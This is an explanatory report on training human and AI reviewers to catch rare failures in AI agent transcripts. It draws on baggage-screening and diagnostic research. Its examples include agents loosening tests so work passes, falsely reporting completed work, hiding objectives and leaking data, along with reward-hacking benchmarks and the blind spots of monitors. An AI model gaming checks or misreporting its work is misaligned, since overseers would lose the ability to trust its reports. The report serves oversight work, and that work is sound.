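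### Bursts of practice with common failures

According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe's group tried seven ways to keep people from missing rare targets, including having them search in pairs and forcing them to answer more slowly. Only a short burst of practice helped people find more of the rare targets. During the practice, targets were common and people learned after each answer whether they were right.

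The way feedback was given mattered a lot in the experiments that *Curing the Prevalence Effect in Visual Search* (2010) describes, in which volunteers searched simulated X-rays of bags for guns and knives. Adding bursts with many weapons to long runs of mostly safe bags didn't work on its own. People became readier to report a weapon during a burst, but became reluctant to report one again just as fast when it ended. When the researchers gave full feedback during bursts of 40 bags and none in between, people missed 21 percent of the rare weapons, compared with 45 percent without the bursts. That was close to the 18 percent they missed when weapons were common.

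Caruso and colleagues' explanation for this is that people who get feedback only during the bursts use the bursts to estimate how common targets are and carry that estimate into the rest of the work. Feedback on live cases would correct the estimate, so a transcript reviewer whose flags often come back from the engineers as false alarms might lose the benefit of a burst within days.

Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013) tested bursts on 125 newly trained airport screeners in *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners*. The screeners searched three blocks of bags with few threats, then a burst block in which half the bags held a threat and every answer got feedback, then a final block with few threats. They did better in the final block than in the first three, and needed less evidence to report a threat. General practice could explain some of the improvement, since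 the burst always came fourth. But the burst seems to have worked even though the screeners presumably knew that threats are rare at airports.

It is less clear how long the effect lasts. In the study of moles and melanomas, Wolfe also checked how each block of 80 photographs affected the next. People were readier to report melanoma after a block with feedback in which half the photographs showed it, and less ready after a block with feedback in which only 20 percent did. These shifts were modest, at 0.2 to 0.5 standard deviations, and blocks without feedback had little or no effect. The shifts were as large at the end of the next block as at the start, and showed no sign of fading overnight. But the study lasted only six days, and 84 percent of the pairs of blocks were less than a day apart.

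People's ability to tell melanomas from moles hardly changed, so a burst won't help someone who doesn't know what makes an edited test suspicious. It also produces more false alarms. Suppose a reviewer with a d′ of 2 reads 1,000 transcripts, 20 of which contain a failure, and a burst cuts the miss rate by as much as in the baggage experiment:

| | Without bursts | With bursts |
|---|---|---|
| Miss rate | 45% | 21% |
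| Failures caught | 11 | 16 |
| Sound transcripts flagged | 30 | 114 |

Each extra failure caught comes with about 17 more false alarms. By the formula for the best criterion, this tradeoff is worthwhile if a miss does 49 times as much harm as a false alarm, but not if it does only ten times as much.

Bursts would also take longer with transcripts. People can search 40 bags in a few minutes, but 40 agent logs at ten minutes each would fill most of a working day. An employer could use short excerpts instead, such as the 30 lines around a changed test. But excerpts give no practice in reading a long log to the end, and reviewers probably miss some failures because they stop reading early.

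A more devious method is to tell people that they have missed targets when they haven't. Schwark and colleagues did this to searchers, who then missed fewer real targets, as described by Wolfe and by Caruso and colleagues. This would be a bad idea for AI oversight, because a reviewer who is told that sound work was a failure learns something false about what failures look like.

### Telling look-alikes apart

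The man who thought the loosened test was maintenance made a mistake like that of a doctor who confuses two diseases with similar symptoms. Mamede, de Carvalho-Filho and colleagues (2020), in *‘Immunising’ physicians against availability bias in diagnostic reasoning*, note that teaching doctors about the biases behind such mistakes has made them more aware of bias but has largely failed to reduce their errors. They tried teaching doctors more about the diseases instead.

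In a two-hour session, 91 trainee doctors at eight Brazilian hospitals studied written cases. Half studied diseases that cause jaundice, and the rest studied diseases that cause chronic diarrhea. For each case, they chose a diagnosis and listed the findings for and against it. They then listed the findings for and against other possible diagnoses and picked out the findings that pointed to only one disease. Finally, they compared their lists with those of experts to see what they had overlooked.

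A week later, each doctor read a case of either hepatitis, which causes jaundice, or inflammatory bowel disease, which causes diarrhea. The case was meant to put that disease in the doctor's mind. The doctors then diagnosed six new cases. Three resembled hepatitis and three resembled bowel disease, but all six were something else. The table shows their average scores, from 0 to 1, by whether the doctor had studied that group of diseases.

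| | Had just read about the look-alike disease | Had not |
|---|---|---|
| Had studied this group of diseases | 0.40 | 0.41 |
| Had studied the other group | 0.24 | 0.36 |

The lesson helped most when a recent case had biased the doctor towards the wrong answer. Without that bias, the difference between 0.41 and 0.36 could easily be due to chance. Even doctors who had studied the right diseases got most of the cases wrong, but Mamede and colleagues had deliberately chosen hard ones.

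*Specific Disease Knowledge as Predictor of Susceptibility to Availability Bias* reports a similar pattern among 62 trainee doctors in the Netherlands. Each doctor diagnosed four cases that resembled a disease they had recently seen. Those who knew more of the findings that distinguish the diseases mistook an average of 0.35 cases for the recently seen disease, compared with 0.97 for those who knew less. The experiment measured this knowledge but didn't teach it, so the more knowledgeable doctors may just have been better doctors.

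For reviewers of AI behavior, an exercise of this kind would pair a failure with honest work that resembles it. Suppose a second agent works for a company that has started rounding cash totals to the nearest five cents. An old test still expects $19.99, so the agent changes it to expect exactly $20.00.

| Finding | Loosened test | Updated test |
|---|---|---|
| The agent changed a test file | Yes | Yes |
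| All tests pass at the end | Yes | Yes |
| The company's requirements had changed | No | Yes |
| The new test would still catch a total of $20.01 | No | Yes |
| The closing report mentions the change | No | Yes |

Both transcripts show a changed file and a clean test run, so the signs that are easiest to notice don't distinguish them. The most useful question is probably whether the new test would still catch the original bug. A reviewer who has learned to ask this could also apply it when an agent deletes or skips a test, a case that a rule about five-cent tolerances wouldn't cover.

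### Short lessons on AI text and faces

Untrained people are often poor at recognizing AI output. The 1,054 participants in *Can Humans Tell?* (2026) could not tell AI-written news from human-written news. Their performance also declined after about 30 items, which is a reason to keep practice sessions short.

Feedback can help even if nobody explains the answers. Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025), in *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*, showed 254 Czech speakers 17 pairs of short texts, one by a person and one by GPT-4o. People who learned the answer after every pair chose correctly 65.1 percent of the time, compared with 55.4 percent for people who didn't. The odds of a correct answer rose by about 5 percent per pair in the feedback group, while the other group did not improve.

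People without feedback relied heavily on the assumption that the more readable text was the human one. They did worst when they felt most certain, and were wrong more often than right at the highest confidence level. People with feedback relied less on readability. Every pair contained exactly one AI text, so people with feedback could not have raised their scores by saying "AI" more often. They must have become better at telling the texts apart.

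Milička and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment that compared three short lessons on AI text: written advice about clues, labeled examples, and labeled pairs to compare. Only the labeled examples significantly improved people's performance. Real transcripts labeled with the correct answers may therefore be more useful to a new reviewer than a list of warning signs.

Training people to spot AI-made faces has had limited success. *Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces* (Gray, Davis and colleagues, 2025) tested a five-minute lesson that pointed out flaws in AI-made faces, such as a tooth in the exact middle of the mouth, and included ten practice faces with feedback. Ordinary viewers who took the lesson caught 51 percent of the fakes, compared with 31 percent for a separate group without it. But the trained viewers also called about half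 of the real faces fake, so they did no better than chance. The untrained viewers did worse than chance because they found the fakes more convincing than real faces.

Super-recognizers, people exceptionally good at recognizing faces, gained about as much from the lesson but started from a higher level. After training, they caught 64 percent of the fakes and could tell them from real faces better than chance (d′ of 0.74). For an employer, choosing the right people may matter as much as training them.

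*Training humans for synthetic face image detection* reports a smaller benefit in another experiment, with 184 people. Those who took a short lesson were 2.79 percentage points more accurate than a control group. They got better at spotting fakes but worse at recognizing real faces. An employer who counted only the failures that reviewers caught after a lesson would miss the added false alarms, and might mistake a greater readiness to flag failures for better judgment.

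### What a 7 looks like

To make severity grades more consistent, an employer could use frame-of-reference training, which industrial psychologists use with managers who rate employees. Raters learn what each level of a scale means, grade examples, and then compare their grades with the agreed ones and the reasons for them.

Two meta-analyses found that this training makes ratings more accurate. *Rater Training for Performance Appraisal* (Woehr and Huffcutt, 1994) reported an average improvement of 0.83 standard deviations. *Rater Training Revisited* (Roch, Woehr and colleagues, 2012), which covered more studies, estimated 0.50. An improvement of 0.50 makes the average trained rater more accurate than about 69 percent of untrained raters.

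Accuracy in this research usually means agreement with experts' grades. Training can therefore teach reviewers to apply a standard, but it can't show that the standard is right. If the trainers underrate the seriousness of loosened tests, they will teach reviewers to do the same. Experts may also disagree on the standard, as the psychiatrists who rated answers about suicide did. The employer then has to choose one before the training starts.

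Below is a draft scale for one kind of failure, a false report of completed work. The examples are invented.

| Level | What the reader of the report faces | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Minor | The false detail wouldn't change any decision | The agent says it checked the spelling twice but did so once |
| 2. Moderate | The reader may rely on the claim, but normal use will soon expose it | The agent says a web page is live, but the link gives an error |
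| 3. Serious | The reader will probably rely on the claim, and normal use won't expose it soon | The agent says it tested the refund code but never ran the tests |
| 4. Critical | As in level 3, and relying on the claim could cause harm that nobody can undo | The agent says a backup is complete when it isn't, and the user is about to erase the original |

The scale needs rules to guard against known mistakes. Reviewers should grade what a reasonable reader would take the report to mean, so a technically true sentence can still count as false. They should ignore whether any harm followed, because people tend to forgive near misses. They should give little weight to excuses the agent wrote in its own log, because such excuses seem to have misled Anthropic's investigators in July 2026.

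Under these rules, the invoice agent gets a 3. "All 212 tests pass" was true, but a reader would take it to mean the invoices were right, and a total off by two cents could go unnoticed for months. The agent doesn't get a 4, because the company can refund the customers.

In a training session, reviewers might grade a dozen transcripts alone, see the agreed grades, discuss the differences, and then grade a dozen new ones. Most of the examples should fall near the boundary between two grades, since reviewers rarely need help telling a 1 from a 4. Rereading a few of them every month might also keep reviewers from applying the scale differently after weeks of grading cases of deleted files. The benefit of monthly rereading is a guess, because research on frame-of-reference training mostly concerns ratings of employees, not AI.

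### Practice for the unexpected

Lessons and scales cover failures that someone has already described. Airlines have a similar problem, because the emergencies pilots rehearse may look different in the air. In *The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events*, Casner, Geven and Williams (2013) tested 18 airline pilots in a simulator on stalls, wind shear and engine failure at takeoff. When an emergency was presented as it had been in training, the pilots responded well and in similar ways. When the same emergency came as a surprise, their responses were less appropriate and varied widely, which suggests that some of what they had learned for the exercise did not carry over.

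More varied practice may help. In *Training Pilots for Unexpected Events*, Landman, van Oorschot and colleagues (2018) had 20 pilots practice handling faults in an unfamiliar type of aircraft. Ten practiced in a predictable way, and the other ten practiced with the same faults in a varied, unpredictable way. The second group took longer to identify faults during practice, but they understood the problem better and performed better in a surprise test at the end. Judging the two courses by performance during training would therefore have favored the less effective one.

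Twenty pilots is a small sample, and both groups had practiced using the knowledge that the surprise test required. The experiment supports shuffling known failures and changing how they look, but it provides less evidence about completely new kinds of failure.

Reviewers could prepare for rare failures by learning what normal work looks like. *Improved X-ray baggage screening sensitivity with ‘targetless’ search training* describes four experiments in which novices learned to recognize 14 kinds of harmless object found in luggage. They could then search bags effectively for threats, including kinds that are hard to predict, by looking for whatever didn't belong. A transcript reviewer might similarly learn the usual reasons for an agent to open a network connection or edit a test, and examine anything else more closely. This should help reviewers catch an agent that posts thousands of messages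 on a dormant wiki, but it should help less with silent failures that resemble routine work. Reviewers would probably also have far more to learn than baggage screeners, because agents' harmless behavior is more varied than the contents of luggage.

Reviewers may get their most realistic practice from an AI with a deliberately planted fault. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) built one for *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They first taught a language model about supposed errors in reward models, the systems that score an AI's answers during training. One supposed error was giving recipes higher scores for including chocolate, even when it didn't suit the dish. They then trained the model to exploit some of these errors, and it also exploited others that the training had never rewarded. Its hidden objective was to get high scores from reward models, even when that made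 its answers worse.

Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective or how it had acquired it. Three teams identified the objective by searching the training data, probing the model's behavior and examining its internal activity. The fourth team, which could only talk to the model, did not identify it.

Marks and colleagues wanted to know whether such audits are possible, so they didn't measure whether the exercise made anyone a better auditor. But participants aren't told what to look for, and they find out afterwards what they missed. Reviewers seldom get both. Participants also have to work from a single odd clue, such as chocolate in a soup, to a general explanation. Ordinary reviewers could do a smaller version with a folder of transcripts from an agent with a planted fault. Some of the folders should come from a normal agent, or people will learn to expect a fault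 in every folder.

### Fading and crowding out

Most of these experiments tested people soon after training. Gray and colleagues tested their viewers right after the five-minute lesson, and Mamede and colleagues waited a week. These experiments therefore give little guidance on how often to retrain someone who sees a failure once a year. An employer could find out by giving reviewers fresh practice cases after a week, a month and three months, and repeating the training when their scores drop.

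What reviewers remember may also go out of date. The University of Illinois' *Airport baggage screeners may need continuing education, study indicates* describes a study of searches for knives in X-ray images. The researchers suggested that screeners see a variety of weapons in their first training, and that they may need further training as new weapons appear. AI changes faster than weapons do, and the lesson on faces relies on flaws that the next image generator may not produce. One expert on AI writing has already failed in this way, when a newer model began to use contractions and slang.

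Training can also make people pay too much attention to whatever they were taught. In the Brazilian experiment, reading a single case of hepatitis or bowel disease was enough to mislead doctors who hadn't studied the look-alike diseases. A vivid briefing on reward hacking could mislead reviewers in the same way. They might see cheating in the honest agent's updated test, or search every log for edited tests and overlook an agent that emailed a customer list to a stranger.

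Teaching reviewers to recognize the failure alongside honest behavior that resembles it should reduce false accusations. To check whether the lesson makes reviewers worse at catching other failures, an employer could include failures the lesson never mentioned in the practice cases and test reviewers before and after the lesson. If they then catch more edited tests but fewer leaked customer lists, the lesson has only shifted their attention from one failure to another.

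## Can seeded cases, panels and AI judges catch what single reviewers miss?

After training, reviewers go back to a queue in which failures are rare and nobody tells them what they missed. An employer can plant failures in the queue and have several people or an AI model read each transcript. These measures should help most with failures people already know about.

### Fake guns in real suitcases

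Many airports test their screeners with threat image projection. Software inserts a prerecorded X-ray of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a passenger's bag, usually in 1 to 4 percent of bags. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button and learns at once whether the software put it there. If it did, the screener checks the bag again without the fake item. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) explain in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* that the fakes make threats less rare, provide feedback that screeners would otherwise lack, and measure what share of threats each person catches. Under EU rules, screeners who catch too few have to retrain and pass a test before they return to work.

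An AI company could seed its transcripts in the same way, by inserting a loosened test into a copy of a sound log. Reviewer D had a perfect record only because nobody rechecked the 15 failures she had passed. If her next 1,000 transcripts included 30 seeded failures that were equally hard to spot, her supervisor would find that she had missed about 22 of them.

Scores on fake threats seem to reflect real skill. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025) analyzed 1.2 million fakes that 728 screeners at one airport saw over four years. The airport also ran covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items past the checkpoint. A screener whose score on the fakes was one standard deviation higher had nearly 50 percent higher odds of catching the real item. That would take an average screener's catch rate from 79 percent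 to about 85 percent. An earlier study that Buser and colleagues cite found a moderate correlation in one dataset and none in another.

However, the scores overstate performance, because screeners caught a larger share of the fakes than of the smuggled items. The scores also rose over the four years, but Buser and colleagues can't tell whether the screeners had improved or had come to recognize the fakes, since each type of X-ray machine drew on a library of only about 1,000 images.

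Some fakes are also easy to spot. When Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 screeners to rate 600 of these images, the ratings implied that 34 percent of projected images were unrealistic. In some, the fake item seemed to pass through a solid object. Others showed a gun on top of a small purse, where a terrorist would be unlikely to put it. Screeners who learn to look for such oddities will get better at finding fakes but not real weapons. A seeded transcript could have similar giveaways, such as an edit in a different coding style from the rest of the log.

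Measuring one person also takes many seeded cases. Buser and colleagues found that about 100 were enough for a rough comparison of screeners, but a score with consequences for someone's job needed 214 on average. A transcript reviewer who reads 50 logs a day, 3 percent of them seeded, would take about 67 working days to see 100 seeded failures and 143 to see 214. Measuring how well that reviewer spots edited tests in particular would take longer. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005) recommends a large library that represents the items screeners need to find. Such a library is harder to build for AI failures than for weapons.

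Somebody then has to use the results. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO, 2016) found that airports had not sent complete results to the national database, which limited the use of those results in training.

The airport's system recorded only hits and misses on the fakes, so a screener who flagged every bag would have scored 100 percent. To avoid this, an AI company could also seed sound work that resembles a failure, such as the agent that honestly updated an old test. The company should also be careful about how it tells reviewers that a case they flagged was not seeded. Airport screeners who get such a message may conclude that the bag is safe, when the suspicious item could be a real bomb.

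Seeding at this rate is probably more useful for measuring misses than for preventing them. Neither airport study compared detection with and without fake threats. Reviewers whose queue contained 3 percent seeded failures would still be subject to the low-prevalence effect, which was strong in Wolfe's luggage searches at a similar rate.

### When the majority misses more

Companies that pay people to label data often mix in gold-standard items, which have known answers, and give labelers feedback on them. The companies can make failures far more common among these items than in the rest of the work. Epping, Caplin and colleagues tested this in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), using images of white blood cells, some of which were abnormal blast cells.

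Epping and colleagues first reanalyzed an earlier experiment with students, who knew what share of the images showed blast cells but got no feedback during the main task. When the share was 10 percent, the students missed 51.1 percent of the blast cells on average. The researchers then randomly drew seven students' answers for each image and took the majority answer. Majorities made fewer mistakes than individuals in most conditions, but at 10 percent prevalence they missed more blast cells than individuals did.

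The reason is simple with three voters. If each has a probability *p* of being right, and they answer independently, the majority is right with probability

p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

The first term is the chance that all three are right, and the second is the chance that exactly two are. The total is greater than *p* only if *p* is above one half. Majority voting favors whichever answer is more common, so when most people miss a failure, adding voters makes the panel more likely to miss it.

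The field experiment included 290 annotators on DiagnosUs, an app where people compete for small prizes by labeling medical images. Annotators received feedback on a third of the images they saw, the gold-standard images, which also determined the prizes. They received no feedback on the other two thirds, 20 percent of which showed blast cells. Epping and colleagues randomly divided the app's users into groups. For some groups, 20 percent of the gold-standard images showed blast cells, and for others 50 percent did. Some groups answered yes or no, while others used a slider to say how likely it was that the image showed a blast cell.

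When 20 percent of the images with feedback showed blast cells, annotators missed about 35 to 40 percent of the blast cells in the images without feedback and wrongly flagged 10 to 15 percent of the normal cells. When the share was 50 percent, they missed fewer blast cells and raised more false alarms, although the images without feedback had not changed and the overall share of blast cells had risen only from 20 to 30 percent. The bursts of practice with luggage had a similar effect, but here the practice was part of the work.

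An employer who gives reviewers feedback on a half-and-half mix of failures and acceptable cases needs a different set to measure them, because their scores on that mix won't show how they perform when failures are rare. Epping and colleagues recommend a separate monitoring set with a realistic share of failures.

### From a number to a verdict

Epping and colleagues also combined nine judgments per image. With 20 percent blast cells in the feedback, a majority vote on yes-or-no answers missed 28 percent of blast cells, while averaging the nine probabilities from the slider missed far fewer. If four people put the probability of a blast cell at 90 percent and five put it at 40 percent, the vote is five to four against, but the average is 62 percent.

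People's probabilities can be consistently too low or too high. Epping and colleagues corrected them with a formula that works on log-odds:

ln[f/(1 − f)] = α × ln[p/(1 − p)] + β

Here *p* is the original probability and *f* the corrected one. Raising β increases every estimate, and an α above 1 pushes estimates away from 50 percent. The gold-standard items supply the true answers needed to choose α and β.

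Epping and colleagues first fitted the formula to each person separately, and then to the averages of nine corrected ratings. The table shows the results when 20 percent of the feedback items were blast cells:

| Verdict based on | Blast cells missed | Other cells flagged |
|---|---|---|
| One person's original rating | 35–40% | 10–15% |
| One person's corrected rating | About 58–60% | About 3% |
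| Average of nine corrected ratings | About 55% | Under 3% |
| The same average, corrected again | About 9% | About 3% |

Correcting individuals' ratings increased misses. If only one cell in five is a blast cell, someone who can't tell what a cell is should put the probability that it is a blast cell well below 50 percent. A corrected rating may therefore be a good estimate and still lead to a miss when the cutoff is 50 percent. Epping and colleagues also warn that one person may see too few gold-standard items for a stable correction.

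Averaging doesn't solve this, because the average of nine mild suspicions is still mild. Suppose nine people each say 36 percent when the base rate is 20 percent. Each person's evidence raised the odds from 0.25 to 0.56, a factor of 2.25. If their evidence were independent, the combined probability would be over 99 percent. They were looking at the same picture, so their evidence isn't fully independent and the right figure is lower, but it should still be well above 36 percent. In an example that Epping and colleagues plot, roughly 75 percent of the images with an average rating between 29 and 43 percent were blast cells.

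The second correction closes this gap. With illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 1.67, it would raise an average of 36 percent to 75 percent, but an average of 5 percent to only 22 percent, so cells that nobody suspected would stay below the cutoff.

A miss rate of 9 percent is impressive, but the method needs nine judgments per case and many cases with known answers. The experiment covered only one yes-or-no task, and the "rare" target made up a fifth of the images. Having nine people judge a cell also takes much less work than having nine people read an agent's log. A company could try the method on short excerpts, asking several reviewers to estimate the chance that a changed test hides a bug. The correction would then fit edited tests, but there's no reason to expect the same α and β to suit invented tools.

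### How many flags should count?

If reviewers give only yes-or-no answers, a majority vote is a bad way to combine them when each misses more than half of the failures. Suppose seven reviewers read every transcript, and each independently catches 40 percent of failures and wrongly flags 5 percent of sound work. The binomial formula gives the chance that at least a certain number of them flag the same transcript:

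| Flags needed | Failures caught | Sound work flagged |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer working alone | 40% | 5% |
| 1 of 7 | 97% | 30% |
| 2 of 7 | 84% | 4.4% |
| 3 of 7 | 58% | 0.4% |
| 4 of 7 (a majority) | 29% | 0.02% |

A majority vote catches fewer failures than a single reviewer. If one flag is enough, the panel misses almost no failures, but in 1,000 transcripts with 20 failures it also flags nearly 300 sound ones. Requiring two flags looks like the best compromise, because the panel then catches about 17 of the 20 failures with about 43 false alarms, which is better than a single reviewer on both counts.

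Real panels won't match these figures, because some failures are hard for everybody. In the experiment with silent defects in code, nine of 12 people fixed the program that ignored refunds, but only one of 12 fixed the timetable program. Those rates average 42 percent, close to the 40 percent in the table. If each of seven reviewers had a 42 percent chance of catching each defect, at least one would catch it 98 percent of the time. With the actual rates, a panel of seven would catch the refund defect almost always but the timetable defect only 46 percent of the time, for an average of 73 percent.

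A shared blind spot can be worse than that. If nobody on the panel has heard of reward hacking, they may flag edited tests no more often than sound work. Every rule in the table would then catch edited tests only as often as it raises false alarms, no matter how many people the employer adds. Agreement among the seven would look reassuring but would be very weak evidence that the work is sound.

### Asking a model to read the logs

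Few companies can pay seven people to read every log, so many use AI judges, which are language models that read and grade transcripts. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) tested how well such models detect reward hacking. Its benchmark, TRACE, has 517 AI-written transcripts of coding work, 249 of them benign. Three software engineers checked the transcripts.

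The best model, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, scored 45 percent when it judged transcripts one at a time, on a measure that penalizes both misses and false alarms. Its score rose to 63 percent when it could compare transcripts in groups of up to ten. Claude Opus 4.5 never raised a false alarm on single transcripts but missed many hacks, much like reviewer D. Comparison raised its score by 34 percentage points, the largest gain of any model.

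Comparison may help because an odd edit stands out more next to ordinary ones. The models also did better when 90 percent of the transcripts in a group were benign than when 25 percent were. This is a useful difference from human reviewers, who tend to miss more failures when failures are rare. But even where hacks were rarest, they made up one in ten transcripts, and nobody knows whether the advantage would hold at one in a thousand.

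The models were much better at naming mechanical hacks, such as changed tests, than at naming hacks that depend on context, such as leaking information or misusing a tool. When they missed a hack, their explanations often noted that the user in the transcript had accepted the work, or that the agent had been open about its shortcut. They also dismissed some hacks as poor engineering. People might excuse the loosened invoice test for similar reasons.

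AI judges do better on a broader benchmark. Quan, Opryshko and colleagues (2026), in *RH-Detect*, combined reward-hacking data from eleven public sources and tested six inexpensive models on six of those sources. The best could rank a random hack as more suspicious than a random clean transcript about 96 percent of the time. The table gives the accuracy of the two strongest models that completed every test:

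| Type of hack | Example | Qwen 3.5 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward tampering | Making the function that checks answers always pass | 99% | 100% |
| Output style gaming | Adding superlatives to a letter because the score counts positive words | 95% | 95% |
| Deception | Finding the answer in a file, then inventing plausible guesses | 91% | 92% |
| Evaluation gaming | Hard-coding the answers that a test expects | 91% | 92% |
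| Environment exploitation | Changing a time limit instead of fixing slow code | 72% | 67% |

The last row is based on only 43 examples. The invoice agent's edit would count as evaluation gaming, so models like these might catch it fairly often.

The models did worse on the sort of material that transcript reviewers read. On TRACE and the other source made up of long transcripts of agents using tools, four of the stronger models were 11 to 16 percentage points less accurate than on the remaining sources, and the share of hacks they caught fell by 25 to 28 points. The sources differ in many ways, so length may not be the cause. Stronger models have since come out and would probably score higher.

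Even an imperfect AI judge could make failures less rare in the transcripts that people review. Gemini wrongly flagged 2.2 percent of clean transcripts. If 1 transcript in 1,000 contained a failure and the model caught it, a human reviewer would have to read about 23 flagged transcripts to find it, instead of all 1,000. But no human would see the failures the model missed, so the company would still need people to read a random sample of the transcripts it passed, preferably with some seeded failures among them.

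### Nine models, two votes

Using several AI judges is cheaper than hiring several people, but the judges tend to make the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this with nine models from seven families. Their task was to say whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The number of independent votes that a panel is worth is

k / [1 + (k − 1)r]

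where *k* is the number of judges and *r* is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.39, the answer is 2.2. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one. The panel's majority verdict was right 72.0 percent of the time, and the best single model 71.8 percent. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes hardly helped.

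Using judges from different companies may not help much either. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found that GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right on 91 to 93 percent of one set of comparisons between answers, but made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Adding five weaker models to a panel of six leading ones doubled the number of effective independent votes, from 1.9 to 3.8. But the majority verdict of the three leading models was still slightly more accurate than the mixed panel's, so independence doesn't help much if it comes from judges who are often wrong.

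By Kohli's measure, human panels were equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes, more than the AI panels. But the correct answer for each item was defined as the majority answer from 100 people, so a mistake that most people make would count as correct. This makes humans look more independent than they are.

### Who wrote the answer key?

This problem affects AI judges in general, because developers often use human labels to train or check them. Epping and colleagues trained image classifiers on the crowd's labels and tested them against the true answers. Labels that missed 28 percent of blast cells produced classifiers that missed 24 percent, so most of the human error carried over to the software. Among classifiers in the low-prevalence feedback condition, those trained on the twice-corrected ratings missed the fewest blast cells.

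Gaps in what people recognize can do as much damage when people only check the AI judge. Suppose 1,000 transcripts contain 100 failures, but the people who labeled them recognized only 60. A judge that flags exactly those 60 gets a perfect score. A better judge that flags all 100 appears to raise 40 false alarms, and its measured accuracy is 96 percent, so a developer who trusts the labels will choose the worse judge.

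TRACE may have a mild version of this flaw. The engineers who checked its transcripts rejected about 19 percent of them, and more often when the hack was subjective. Deshpande and colleagues report that people are good at recognizing both mechanical and contextual hacks, but they had already removed the rejected transcripts from the benchmark.

Training a judge to recognize hacks in some datasets can also make it worse at recognizing unfamiliar kinds in another. Quan and colleagues trained a small model on five of their six sources at a time and tested it on the one left out. Training improved it on five of the sources, but on the other its ability to rank hacks above clean answers fell from 87 to 73 percent.

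Researchers can avoid relying on human labels by building tasks in which cheating is measurable. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) gave agents data-analysis tasks with a planted shortcut that raised the score on a public test but not on a hidden one. A large gap between the two scores shows that an agent's apparent success isn't real, even if a human reviewer would have missed it.

The gap isn't enough to classify every run. In one task, the labels were coin flips, so an honest agent could do no better than chance. Two AI judges agreed on 94 percent of runs across all tasks, but on this one, one judge classified 12 percent of runs as reward hacking and the other 21 percent. Agents on this task often looked at answers they weren't supposed to use but did no better on the hidden test, and whether that counts as reward hacking depends on the definition.

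### Failures that nobody has thought to plant

Someone has to think of a failure before they can seed it or use it to correct reviewers' ratings. Before OpenAI's agents took over a dormant wiki, a library of seeded cases was unlikely to include agents writing thousands of posts on one. The company can now add variations, such as agents that fill an abandoned forum or an unused shared calendar. Prasad and colleagues likewise acknowledge that their three shortcuts don't cover every way an agent could cheat.

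Some of these methods can still catch failures that nobody anticipated. A hidden test will expose an inflated score even if the agent used a trick nobody had imagined, as long as the test measures what the company wants. The models that compared transcripts side by side had not seen the list of 54 hacks, so they had to work out what looked wrong without it. If one flag is enough, a panel needs only one person to notice a problem. But an employer can't learn from these methods how many new kinds of failure got through, and a reviewer who catches 95 percent of the seeded cases could miss every new kind.

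## How long should reviewers stay on one task, and who should see the rare cases?

An employer also decides how long reviewers work without a rest, how often they change tasks or teams, and who gets the rare cases. Rotating reviewers might keep them alert, and a newcomer might notice what the regulars have stopped seeing. But reviewers who move too often may lose skills or never see a rare failure. The evidence from airports, hospitals, factories and a bank supports different policies over an hour, a month and a year.

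### An hour at the screen

Under an EU rule, people who inspect X-rays of cabin baggage should normally stop after 20 minutes and must then spend at least ten minutes away from the images. CASRA (2018), a research center for airport security, quotes the rule in its newsletter.

The case for such short spells rests mainly on vigilance experiments, in which people watch a screen for a simple, rare signal. They often start to miss more signals after 15 to 20 minutes, perhaps because sustained attention uses up limited mental resources. Buser (2023), in *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*, points out that a moment's distraction can be enough to miss the signal in these experiments, whereas a baggage screener has to give a verdict on every image. Transcript readers are in much the same position as screeners. Someone who watches an agent work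 in real time is closer to the people in the vigilance experiments, so short spells may suit them better.

One of the studies Buser summarizes, *Why stop after 20 minutes?*, tested the rule on 71 professional screeners. Each did two one-hour sessions, one with threats in an eighth of the bags and one with threats in half. Some rested for ten minutes after every 20 minutes of work, and the others worked straight through. Neither group got worse at telling threats from harmless bags, and both improved slightly after the first 20 minutes. The breaks made no difference to performance, though those without breaks reported more distress.

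The screeners did change how readily they flagged a bag. After the first 20 minutes, they demanded more evidence when threats were less common, and less when threats were common. They had known the proportions from the start but apparently had to experience them before adjusting. The breaks didn't affect this change, so a rest probably won't undo the low-prevalence effect, though a burst of practice sometimes can.

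Buser and colleagues then ran a four-month trial at an airport, where 22 screeners could work for up to an hour and 19 kept to 20 minutes. The longer a session lasted, the fewer planted threats the screeners caught, but only when they were checking many images a minute. Buser suggests that airports could consider sessions of 30 to 40 minutes. The trial may understate the decline, because screeners who were allowed an hour could stop when they felt tired, so the longest sessions would come from people who still felt fresh.

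Mammogram readers also keep performing well as they work through a batch. In England, two people read each mammogram, and if they go through a batch in the same order, they could both be tired when they reach the same women. In *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings*, Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues (2016) randomly chose batches for the two readers to read in opposite orders. The trial covered 360 readers and nearly 1.2 million women. Readers found cancer in 0.88 percent of the women when the orders differed and 0.87 percent when they matched.

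Individual readers hardly seemed to tire. Over 40 cases, the share of women in whom they correctly found cancer held steady, while the share they wanted to recall for tests fell from 6.4 to 4.6 percent because they dismissed more harmless cases. According to Applied Radiology's *U.K. Study*, the researchers think batches of up to 60 are likely to be beneficial. But 40 mammograms take only 20 to 30 minutes, so the trial is weak evidence about a whole afternoon of reading.

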